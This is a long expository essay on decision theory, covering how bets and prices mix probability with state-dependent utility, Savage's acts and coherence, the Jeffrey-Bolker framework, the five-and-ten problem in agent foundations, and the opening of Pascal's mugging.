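U′(x, s) = U(x, s) × P(s)/Q(s)

Q × U′ equals P × U in each state, so every action has the same expected utility as before and the agent makes the same choices. An observer could claim that the agent is 98 per cent sure of the 100-yen state and gives the other two states one per cent each. This claim fits all the bets if the observer also claims that a dollar is 98 times as useful to the agent in those two states as in the 100-yen state.

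Bets reveal only the product of probability and utility, so an agent that learns from them has to learn one of the two some other way. Suppose a program that manages someone's savings notices that its client never buys protection against hyperinflation. The client may think hyperinflation is unlikely, or may expect it and see no use for a payout in currency that has lost its value. In the second case, the client might want gold or farmland instead. To find out which explanation is right, the program could ask the client or check how often the client's past forecasts came true.

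The observer could also vary the prize. Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty includes an axiom that the prize must not affect which of two events an agent prefers to bet on. The currency agent breaks this axiom. For a prize of $1 it is indifferent between the 100-yen state and the 150-yen state, but for a prize of 100 yen it prefers to bet on the 100-yen state. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that state-dependent expected utility amounts to Savage's axioms without this one. If changing the prize changes the agent's preferred bet, the value of at least one prize depends on the state. If the preference stays the same, the observer has learned less, because the dollar and the yen could lose their value together.

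The choice of unit can change what an agent does if the agent ignores probabilities. The minimax rule picks the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. In an example from later work by Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, action *a* loses 0.5 in one state and 2 in the other, while action *b* loses 1 in both, so the rule picks *b*. Suppose the losses are restated in a currency whose unit is worth half as much as the old one in the first state and twice as much in the second. Action *a* then loses 1 in both states, while *b* loses 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the rule picks *a*. An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this reversal if it converts its utilities along with the currency.

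Prediction markets raise the same difficulty. Let p be the probability of an event and m the usefulness of a dollar if the event happens, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. A trader who pays the price in either case breaks even on a $1 contract at

price = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose a claim pays one dollar if a disaster happens. If the disaster has a 20 per cent chance and would leave a dollar a tenth as useful, the claim's fair price is 2.4 cents. A claim that pays a dollar in a recession with the same chance is worth 43 cents if a dollar would then be three times as useful to people who have lost their jobs. An agent that treats either price as a probability will be far from the actual 20 per cent.

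### Sellers ruined by the event they insure

Sometimes the event that triggers the payment also harms the seller. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when the other party to a contract becomes more likely to default in the cases where it owes the most.

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of cover against a disaster with a one per cent chance of happening this year. The insurer fails in one per cent of ordinary years but in 80 per cent of disasters. The cover therefore pays in only a fifth of disasters, and its expected payout is $2 million. A buyer who treats the disaster and the insurer's failure as independent would use the insurer's overall failure rate, about 1.8 per cent a year, and value the cover at 0.01 × 0.982 × $1 billion, or about $9.8 million. The overall rate is misleading because it is averaged mostly over years in which the buyer has no claim.

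The insurer AIG sold a lot of protection on mortgage securities before 2008. When house prices fell, claims grew and AIG became less able to pay them. Its customers collected largely because the American government rescued it. A buyer who had rejected the protection as worthless would have been wrong because of that rescue, which was not part of the contract.

More recently, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry together, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A policy against AI accidents could thus pay out for a leaked database but not for a catastrophe. Because this feasibility failure is confined to one state, checking the insurer's present finances will not reveal it.

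Credit default swaps on US government debt combine both problems. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. When the borrower is the United States, the swap usually pays in euros, because a default would probably weaken the dollar too.

The currency in which cover is paid affects its premium. If the dollar loses 20 per cent against the euro when the American government defaults, dollar cover worth €10 million today pays only €8 million. A buyer who would pay €50,000 a year for €10 million of euro cover should therefore pay no more than the equivalent of €40,000 for the dollar cover. The gap between the two premiums gives a rough estimate of how far traders expect the dollar to fall if the government defaults. Euro cover solves the valuation problem but still carries wrong-way risk, since a bank that sells the swap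 may hold a lot of American government debt itself.

### Bets on the end of the world

No currency helps if the trigger is the end of the world. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who feared that AI might destroy humanity. Caplan (2017) published the terms:

- Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky pays back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of January 1, 2030.
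- The world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface.
- If the official price index disappears or becomes meaningless, the two will agree on another index or a third party, so that Caplan gets back twice his stake in real terms.
- Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.
- Caplan's heirs can collect. Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if they inherited more than $200 from him.

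In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the event. That would make Yudkowsky's claim worthless in a bet on the end of the world, because if he were right there would be nobody to pay him and nothing to buy. Caplan gives the solution in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The pessimist can spend the money while it is still useful, and the optimist gets it back with a bonus if the world survives.

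If the clause about deliberate destruction applied, Caplan would win the bet but could not collect his winnings. He noticed this and wrote that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and financially it hardly does. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of about 5.5 per cent, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that. If both men could otherwise lend or borrow at a real rate of 2 per cent, Yudkowsky would expect to gain only if he put the chance of doom above 35 per cent, because at that probability his expected repayment is $130, about what $100 would grow to at 2 per cent.

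Others have used the same format. Greg Colbourn accepted $250 from Caplan in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 due on the same date, which implies a higher interest rate because less time remained. The post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a separate bet, which began with a €10,000 payment to the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn or his heirs owe €20,000, adjusted for American inflation since April 2024, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. The real interest rate is about 20 per cent a year. The other bettor, who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, is in effect making a high-interest loan.

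These bets are weaker evidence of the pessimists' beliefs than the odds suggest. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that his bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he asked to take the side he hoped would lose. The optimist also faces wrong-way risk, because a borrower who truly expects the world to end has little reason to save, but the debt falls due only if it doesn't end. A reader named Sam came close to identifying this risk when he linked Yudkowsky's creditworthiness to his views on AI.

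### Bets on a much richer world

Money may also change in value because the future goes well. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on yes, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on no.

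At these odds, the yes side gains on average if it gives explosive growth a probability above 20 per cent, provided a dollar is as useful in a boom as without one. Growth of 15 per cent raises this threshold only slightly, to 22 per cent, because with logarithmic utility a dollar is 13 per cent less useful to someone whose income has risen by 15 per cent. If the boom continued until a dollar was half as useful by the time of payment, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If AI had taken the winners' jobs and a dollar was twice as useful to them, it would be 11 per cent. Adjusting for inflation doesn't correct for these changes, because a price index measures what a dollar buys, not how much the recipient needs it.

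OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once warned its own investors about this uncertainty. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the operating agreement of its for-profit arm advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". One reason it gave was that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that the warning also appeared on OpenAI's website, along with a more ordinary one that investors could lose all their money. The warning about AGI would apply even if OpenAI paid them a large return.

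OpenAI's web page *Our structure* no longer displays the warning. Since October 2025, all shareholders have owned the same traditional stock. The warning applied to the previous company structure, so its removal doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI became more confident about money.

The new structure also includes a payoff claim, since the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation receives extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would raise the company's value from about $500 billion at the restructuring to more than $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The page describes the trigger as a set price and mentions no adjustment for inflation, so a tenfold rise in general prices might meet it without any real growth. If the share price rises because AI has transformed the economy, the Foundation will receive the shares in the kind of world the old warning described.

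Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors among the filing's 335, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither the list of extreme risks in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) nor the ten main takeaways in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) includes a warning about the role of money. Short lists can easily omit a sentence from 93 pages, so this is only weak evidence that the filing has no such warning. CBS News, in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had submitted its draft filing confidentially, so its risk factors were not public then.

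### What interest rates say about AI

Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. That risk gives an investor who agrees with him no reason to prefer bonds to Anthropic shares, since extinction makes both worthless, but it does give the investor a reason to save less and spend more now.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish built a forecasting argument on this in 2023. If people expect AI to kill them soon, they have little reason to save. If they expect it to make them rich soon, they also have little reason to save, because a dollar will matter less to them later. Borrowers must then offer higher interest to attract money, so either expectation should raise long-term real rates. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

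r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no extinction risk, r is 3 per cent. Growth of 15 per cent a year raises it to 16 per cent, and a 10 per cent yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2 per cent, raises it to 13 per cent. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 per cent when the argument appeared, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse, in the next few decades.

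The main objection is that investors who foresee the change may have no good way to profit from what they know, so prices never reflect it. Someone who expects AI to transform the world can sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing them and selling them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, after inflation, costs about $55 at a real rate of 2 per cent and $23 at 5 per cent, so a sudden rise from 2 to 5 per cent would earn the short seller $32. But the rise has to come while money is still useful. If other investors change their minds only when the transformation arrives, the short seller will by then be dead, or so rich that $32 hardly matters.

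The three economists reply that a trader only needs to be earlier than the rest of the market. If others come to share the forecast ten years before the event, the short seller has ten years to enjoy the money. This reply is fair if progress is slow and visible, but weak if the event is a sudden catastrophe. Even in the favourable case, the trader must pay to keep the position open for an unknown number of years.

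The direction of the effect is also less certain than the formula suggests. The formula's g is the growth of savers' own consumption, so a worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and abolish wages may save more, which pushes rates down. An interest rate, like the odds in a bet, reflects both how likely people think a future is and how much they would value money in it. A low rate can therefore mean that savers expect little from AI, or that many of them expect to need their savings badly.

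## Acts that assign an outcome to a state where it cannot happen

A contract that pays $10,000 if the dollar collapses is hard to value because a dollar's usefulness depends on the state. An agent could try to avoid this problem by describing the prize more fully, for instance as "$10,000 that buys a used car". That prize is worth about the same whenever the agent receives it, but $10,000 would not buy a used car after a collapse, so the agent has avoided the valuation problem only by assigning the contract an outcome that cannot happen in that state.

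Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the usual foundation for expected utility in economics, derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. The derivation works only if the agent also ranks prizes in states where nobody could deliver them.

### Savage's acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. The consequences are everything the agent might end up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so f(s) is what the agent gets from act f if the true state is s.

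His first example is a cook, called John in Gaifman and Liu's *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015). John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
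| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If John breaks the egg into the bowl, an observer can't tell whether he is confident that it is good or just hates washing saucers. Savage needed many more comparisons to separate beliefs from tastes, so he assumed that the agent ranks every function from states to consequences. Philosophers call this the rectangular field assumption. The table has two states and six different consequences, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions. One of them gives John a six-egg omelet whether the sixth egg is good or rotten.

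An act with the same consequence in every state is a constant act. Savage used constant acts to compare consequences. Consequence *a* is better than *b* if the agent prefers getting *a* in every state to getting *b* in every state. He also used these consequences as prizes in bets that reveal the agent's beliefs. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states the resulting theorem that an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's seven postulates exactly when there are a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

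Savage saw that consequences could not be described loosely. Someone going on a picnic can buy a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but the value of owning a racquet depends on whether the picnic is near a tennis court. He therefore proposed consequences such as "a refreshing swim with friends". But the constant act for that consequence must yield it in every state, including the one where she sits on the beach with her new racquet and watches her friends swim.

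Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, objected that Savage's framework allows nonsensical acts, such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Savage replied that such acts were fanciful but not nonsensical, and Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes him as "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". He could even contemplate a woman who dies, medically speaking, and yet returns to her husband in good health.

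Gaifman and Liu (2018) point out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that Savage's theory requires an agent to do more than imagine a miracle. John can picture a good six-egg omelet that contains a rotten egg, but he must also rank it against ordinary breakfasts and eventually give it a utility. They also give the example of a traveller who reaches the airport and finds that the airline has cancelled the flight. "Arrived by plane" is impossible in that state, yet Savage's agent has to rank an act that has this outcome in it.

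### Sixteen acts, four of them coherent

Decision theorists often label states with the colours of balls in an urn, which hides the problem. Schipper makes it visible by taking literally the requirement that a state determine what would follow from each action, so that a state is a list with one consequence for each action. If an agent can own a firm or not, and can end up with $100 or $0, there are four such states.

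| Action | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own the firm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Two consequences and four states make 2^4 = 16 acts. To separate the sensible ones from the rest, Schipper defines the set of consequences that some action could produce in state s:

C(s) = {c : some available action leads to c in state s}

Here C(s1) contains only $100, C(s4) contains only $0, and C(s2) and C(s3) each contain both. An act f is coherent if f(s) belongs to C(s) in every state, so only 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of the 16 acts are coherent. The table shows those four and three of the incoherent ones.

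| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Don't own the firm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | Yes |
| Own it in s1 and s2 only | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 | Yes |
| Own it in s1 and s3 only | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| $100 whatever happens | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | No, fails in s4 |
| $0 whatever happens | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | No, fails in s1 |
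| The opposite of owning | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | No, fails in s1 and s4 |

The contracts in the third and fourth rows make the agent the owner only in some states. The last row is a financial version of Aumann's example of sunshine in the rain.

Both constant acts are incoherent, and they remain so when actions are added. Suppose the agent can also buy insurance that might pay $100 when the firm is worthless. The full list of states then includes one in which the firm is worthless and the insurance doesn't pay, and "$100 whatever happens" is incoherent there. Adding prizes reduces the share of acts that are coherent. With two actions and a third prize of $50, there are nine states and 19,683 acts, of which 64 are coherent.

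C(s) makes one kind of feasibility check exact. A payoff claim fails in state s if the claimed consequence is not in C(s). An advertisement that guarantees a return in any market fails this check if the agent's model contains even one state where no investment earns that much. But the check detects only conflicts between a claim and a state. Schipper's method of listing states would also produce a state in which watering the stranger's plants brings a million trillion dollars, and the promise is coherent in that state. To reject the promise, the agent has to give that state a probability of zero or close to it, and C(s) doesn't help the agent set that probability.

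### Three repairs and their costs

Schipper considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds none of them satisfactory.

A modeller can drop the states in which some consequence is unavailable. In the firm example this leaves s2 and s3, and every act on those two states is coherent, including the constant ones. But the modeller is then assuming that s1 and s4 cannot happen, although nothing in the agent's choices shows this. An agent looking at a dying industry may think s4 is the most likely state. Dropping states also fails when there are more consequences than actions. John has three actions and six possible consequences, so no state offers all six and the modeller has no states left.

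Leaving out even a very unlikely state can make sensible choices look irrational. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on green, but also prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than green and the second implies the reverse.

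Schipper supposes that a player doesn't quite trust the experimenter and allows for a single brown ball. If that ball is drawn, the two popular bets pay $100 and the other two pay nothing. With 30 balls of each other colour, a bet on red is worth about $34, compared with $33 for green, and a bet on "green or blue" is worth about $67, compared with $66 for "red or blue". Both popular choices therefore maximise expected money.

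Another repair is to keep all the states and allow only coherent acts. An observer then has less evidence about the agent's beliefs, because the four coherent acts allow 6 pairwise comparisons, while all sixteen acts would allow 120. The observer also can't learn anything about the probability of s1 or s4 from the agent's choices, because every coherent act has the same consequence in those states. These probabilities don't affect how an agent that maximises expected utility ranks the acts, since each of these states adds the same amount to every act's expected utility.

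Dropping a state in which two acts have the same payoff can change the choice of a cautious agent, one that considers several probability distributions and picks the act with the best worst-case expectation. In Schipper's example, act *a* pays $132, $0 and −$36 in three states, and act *b* pays $36, $60 and −$36. The agent is unsure whether the states are equally likely or have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst-case expectation is $24 for *a* and $20 for *b*, so the agent picks *a*. If it drops the third state and rescales the probabilities, the worst-case expectation becomes $44 for *a* and $48 for *b*, so it picks *b*.

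The remaining option is to accept incoherent acts, as Savage did. People do sign contracts that contradict themselves, and courts must decide what the parties owe each other. But it is unclear how an experimenter could offer anyone a real choice between two impossible acts, or what the choice would mean.

Allowing only coherent acts looks like the best of the three options for an agent that wants to check a payoff claim. The restriction is mainly a problem for observers who want to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. An agent that already has probabilities in its world model doesn't need to infer them, so it loses little by refusing to rank acts that assign sunshine to a state where it is raining.

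### Two constant acts instead of all of them

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's method but need far fewer miracles. They prove that two constant acts are enough, provided the agent prefers one to the other. Give the better prize a utility of 1 and the worse prize a utility of 0. The derivation then has three steps:

1. The agent compares bets that pay the better prize on different events, and these comparisons determine its probabilities.
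2. For any act whose value lies between the two prizes, find an event E such that the agent is indifferent between the act and a bet that pays the better prize if E happens and the worse prize if it doesn't. The utility of the act is P(E).
3. To value a consequence x that can occur only in a set of states B, take the act that yields x in B and the worse prize everywhere else, and divide its utility by the probability of B.

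u(x in B) = U(x in B, worse prize elsewhere) / P(B)

Suppose John thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the egg is good. He is indifferent between a 32 per cent chance of the better prize, with the worse prize otherwise, and an act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and the worse prize if it is rotten. If the prizes have utilities of 1 and 0, the omelet's utility is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, and John never has to imagine making it with a rotten egg. If he thought there was zero chance that the egg was good, this calculation would divide by zero and leave the omelet's utility undefined. Gaifman and Liu allow any number in that case, because the agent will multiply it by zero.

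Gaifman and Liu's result covers acts with finitely many consequences, which they think is enough for every decision that a person really faces. A bigger difficulty is that even two constant acts are incoherent on Schipper's full list of states. Sums of money may not be suitable prizes, because in the dollar-yen example a change of currency changed the probabilities that an observer inferred. Gaifman and Liu also object to replacing all consequences with money, since much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can value things like omelets directly.

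### Leaving out what the agent thinks impossible

The theory behind Jeffrey's desirability formula doesn't ask agents to rank impossible prizes. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Instead of separate states, consequences and acts, the Jeffrey-Bolker theory has only propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the plane". For two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, the formula becomes

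U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose an agent is undecided between a plane and a train. It gives a probability of 0.45 to choosing the plane and arriving on time, with a utility of 10, and 0.05 to choosing the plane and finding the flight cancelled, with a utility of −5. The utility of choosing the plane is (4.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 8.5. The agent leaves out "The airline cancels the flight and I arrive on it anyway" because that outcome has a probability of zero and would add nothing to the sum, whatever its utility.

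Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein (2025) defend this exclusion in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They start from the view that an agent is a physical system like any other, and they want a model of the agent's preferences to match its own picture of the world. They require the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself (richness), and to leave out whatever the agent is certain cannot happen (austerity).

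Savage's theory has two faults. Its agent has no probabilities for its own acts, and it must rank acts such as "if it rains, a nuclear war occurs, and if it doesn't, aliens attack". An agent that knows it cannot make a war depend on the weather has no reason to have a preference about this act, so any ranking would be arbitrary. Bolker made the same objection to theories that require people to consider lotteries they think cannot occur.

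One difficulty that readers of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raised is that an agent that excludes everything it is certain will not happen cannot consider counterfactuals, such as how things would have gone if it had chosen differently. The reply is that useful regrets are often predictions about later choices. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and learns afterwards which one it was. "I should have entered room B" then means that room B is a good bet next time. The reply comes with the caveat that this doesn't cover every counterfactual, and it doesn't help an agent that faces a choice only once.

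Another reader pointed out that events of probability zero can happen. If a physical constant can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value has probability zero, yet the constant has one of them. The Jeffrey-Bolker algebra avoids such cases because an agent can always narrow a proposition further but can never reach a single exact value. This hardly affects payoff claims, since any payment someone could verify covers a range of values.

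A more practical problem is that ordinary evidence cannot revise a zero. If P(H) = 0, then P(H | E) = 0 for any evidence E with a positive probability. A Citigroup customer who had ruled out ever seeing an $81 trillion balance could not have updated on the screen that showed it. Austerity is therefore safest for logical contradictions, and riskier for things that merely contradict the agent's best theory of banks.

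The Jeffrey-Bolker theory also demands more of the agent than Savage's does. Savage's agent only has to rank acts, but a Jeffrey-Bolker agent has to rank a richly structured set of propositions, including some about its own choices and beliefs. Even then, an observer cannot work out unique probabilities from the ranking without further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record Isaac Levi's objection that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended such probabilities against him.

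Levi's objection matters because an agent that has decided may give its other options a probability of zero. Once the traveller is certain of taking the train, the utility of choosing the plane is 0/0, which is undefined. The traveller could still board the plane, but the formula gives that option no utility, just as it gives none to the impossible outcome of arriving on a cancelled flight.

### The five-and-ten problem

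A puzzle from agent foundations, the study of what it means for a reasoner to have goals and make choices, states this difficulty as a proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent and its world are short programs, and the agent knows the code of both. The world program pays $10 if the agent takes the $10 bill and $5 if it takes the $5 bill.

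The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though taking the five pays less.

The problem arises because, in ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. On a dry day, "if it rains today, the stranger pays me a million dollars" is true even though the stranger has no money. Jeffrey once suggested describing Savage's acts with sentences of this kind, and Joyce objected that on a dry day an agent could then make true any claim about what it gets in the rain. The blog post *Overlapping acts* replies that a sentence the agent can make true isn't necessarily an action the agent can take.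 The proof-searching agent can't use this distinction, because it judges its actions by these sentences alone.

Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof if it searches long enough. Since 5 is larger than 0, it takes the five.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
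4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can follow steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this statement.
5. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

In symbols, with □X for "X has a proof", Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Each step is valid, and the agent never acquires a false belief. "If I take the ten, I get $0" is true in the logical sense because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking will not correct it, because the agent's choice makes the sentence true.

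Once the agent has proved that it will take the five, it can prove that taking the ten would bring any amount, whether $0, $10 or a million trillion dollars. But only the low figures can keep it from taking the ten. If an agent that picks the action with the highest proven payoff had proved, before choosing, that the ten would bring a million dollars, it would take the ten and receive $10. It would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. A planner that overrates an action will discover the error when it acts, but this agent underrates the ten and therefore never tries it.

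The result depends partly on how the agent searches. An agent that checks short proofs first, and acts on the first one it finds about both payoffs, will take the ten here because the genuine proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant note that if the world program is complicated, the shortest proof may be the spurious one, because it bypasses the complications.

Researchers are interested in this puzzle because everything about its world is known and the right choice is obvious, yet it is still hard to define what would happen if the agent acted differently. They don't expect future machines to leave $10 bills on tables. A person sure of taking the $10 bill might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5 bill." That prediction is also odd, but it is harmless because it counts against the worse option.

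### Proposed remedies

An agent is never quite certain what it will do, since its hardware could fail. Giving every action a small probability therefore avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent then expects turning right to go terribly, because it would be malfunctioning when it did so. An agent that turns left for this reason has learned nothing about the road on the right.

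The agent could also try each action at random now and then, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this helps, using a reasoner whose probabilities behave like prices in a betting market. A rich trader can bet that the agent will get little if it takes the ten. As long as the agent takes the five, the market cancels the bet and refunds the stake, so the trader never loses money and the estimate for the ten stays low. Once the agent sometimes takes the ten at random, the trader starts to lose money, and the agent learns to take the ten almost every time.

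Random trials can be disastrous when one of the actions is dangerous. They also measure the wrong thing if other people respond to the agent's character. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random trial, so stealing looks profitable in the trials even though an applicant that planned to steal would not get the job.

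One remedy for agents that rely on proofs is "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. A sound proof system cannot contain such a proof, so the agent can no longer dismiss the ten by proving that it won't take the ten. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that other evidence can reveal an agent's choice. Suppose the agent pictures a number just before choosing it, and a brain scan shows a five. The scan is strong evidence that the agent will choose the five, but it isn't a proof, so the rule doesn't apply.

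*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic, presenting two systems for reasoning about knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem does not hold. A drawback is that the circular argument that misleads the agent with the two bills can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of it play each other, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that, if the limit is high enough, both find such a proof and cooperate. Agents whose logic blocks the theorem would need another way to trust each other.

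A more direct remedy is to stop using the logical "if" for questions about what would happen. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using it that way. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent evaluate taking the ten by replacing itself in the world program with a copy that always takes the ten at this decision. The agent then proves that the world pays this copy $10. It can likewise prove that a copy that always takes the five gets $5. Neither proof depends on what the original agent will do, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

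This also separates two kinds of impossibility that both have probability zero. Taking the ten is "impossible" only because the agent has decided against it, and the agent can insert a copy that takes the ten. No copy can make a good six-egg omelet with a rotten egg. An agent that checks payoff claims should reject the omelet but keep the ten as an option.

A commenter observed that the method is essentially causal decision theory, which evaluates an action as if someone had set it from outside and left everything else unchanged. The method therefore has trouble when other agents can read the agent's code. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent may cooperate only if doing so causes the other player to cooperate. The agent evaluates its options by inserting copies that always cooperate or always defect, and the opponent defects against both because neither responds to it. The agent concludes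 that it should defect, and both players do worse than two DupocBots would. This drawback doesn't arise when the choice is between two bills on a table and no one is reading the agent's code.

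## Promises of happiness or lives instead of money

An agent that wants to keep learning can't assign zero probability to everything its best theories rule out. A swindler can exploit the tiny probabilities that remain, as the mugger does in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal refuses to hand over the 10 livres in his wallet for a promise of 20,000, partly because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger therefore stops offering money and says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness.

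### Pascal hands over his wallet

Pascal measures utility in happy days of life. He thinks 2,000 such days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he doesn't mind waiting for them. Nobody has to print a happy day or find a buyer for it, so the objections about banks and inflation no longer apply. The mugger then leads him through a calculation:

1. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers at one in a quadrillion.
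2. He puts the chance that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes tonight at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16.
3. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, which counts as 1 unit of utility.
4. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair price for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18.

EU(paying) = 10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

The mugger calls this a surplus of nearly 100 units. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

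One weak point is the second step, where Pascal names a probability before he has heard the promise. The philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this in 2009, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* agrees, because "any promise" covers statements that nobody could check. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) wrote an alternative ending in which Pascal refuses to answer because the mugger might promise him a round square chocolate cake. But hearing the promise first helps Pascal only if he then lowers his probability enough, and the mugger can always promise more.

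### Five dollars or a great many lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced and named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

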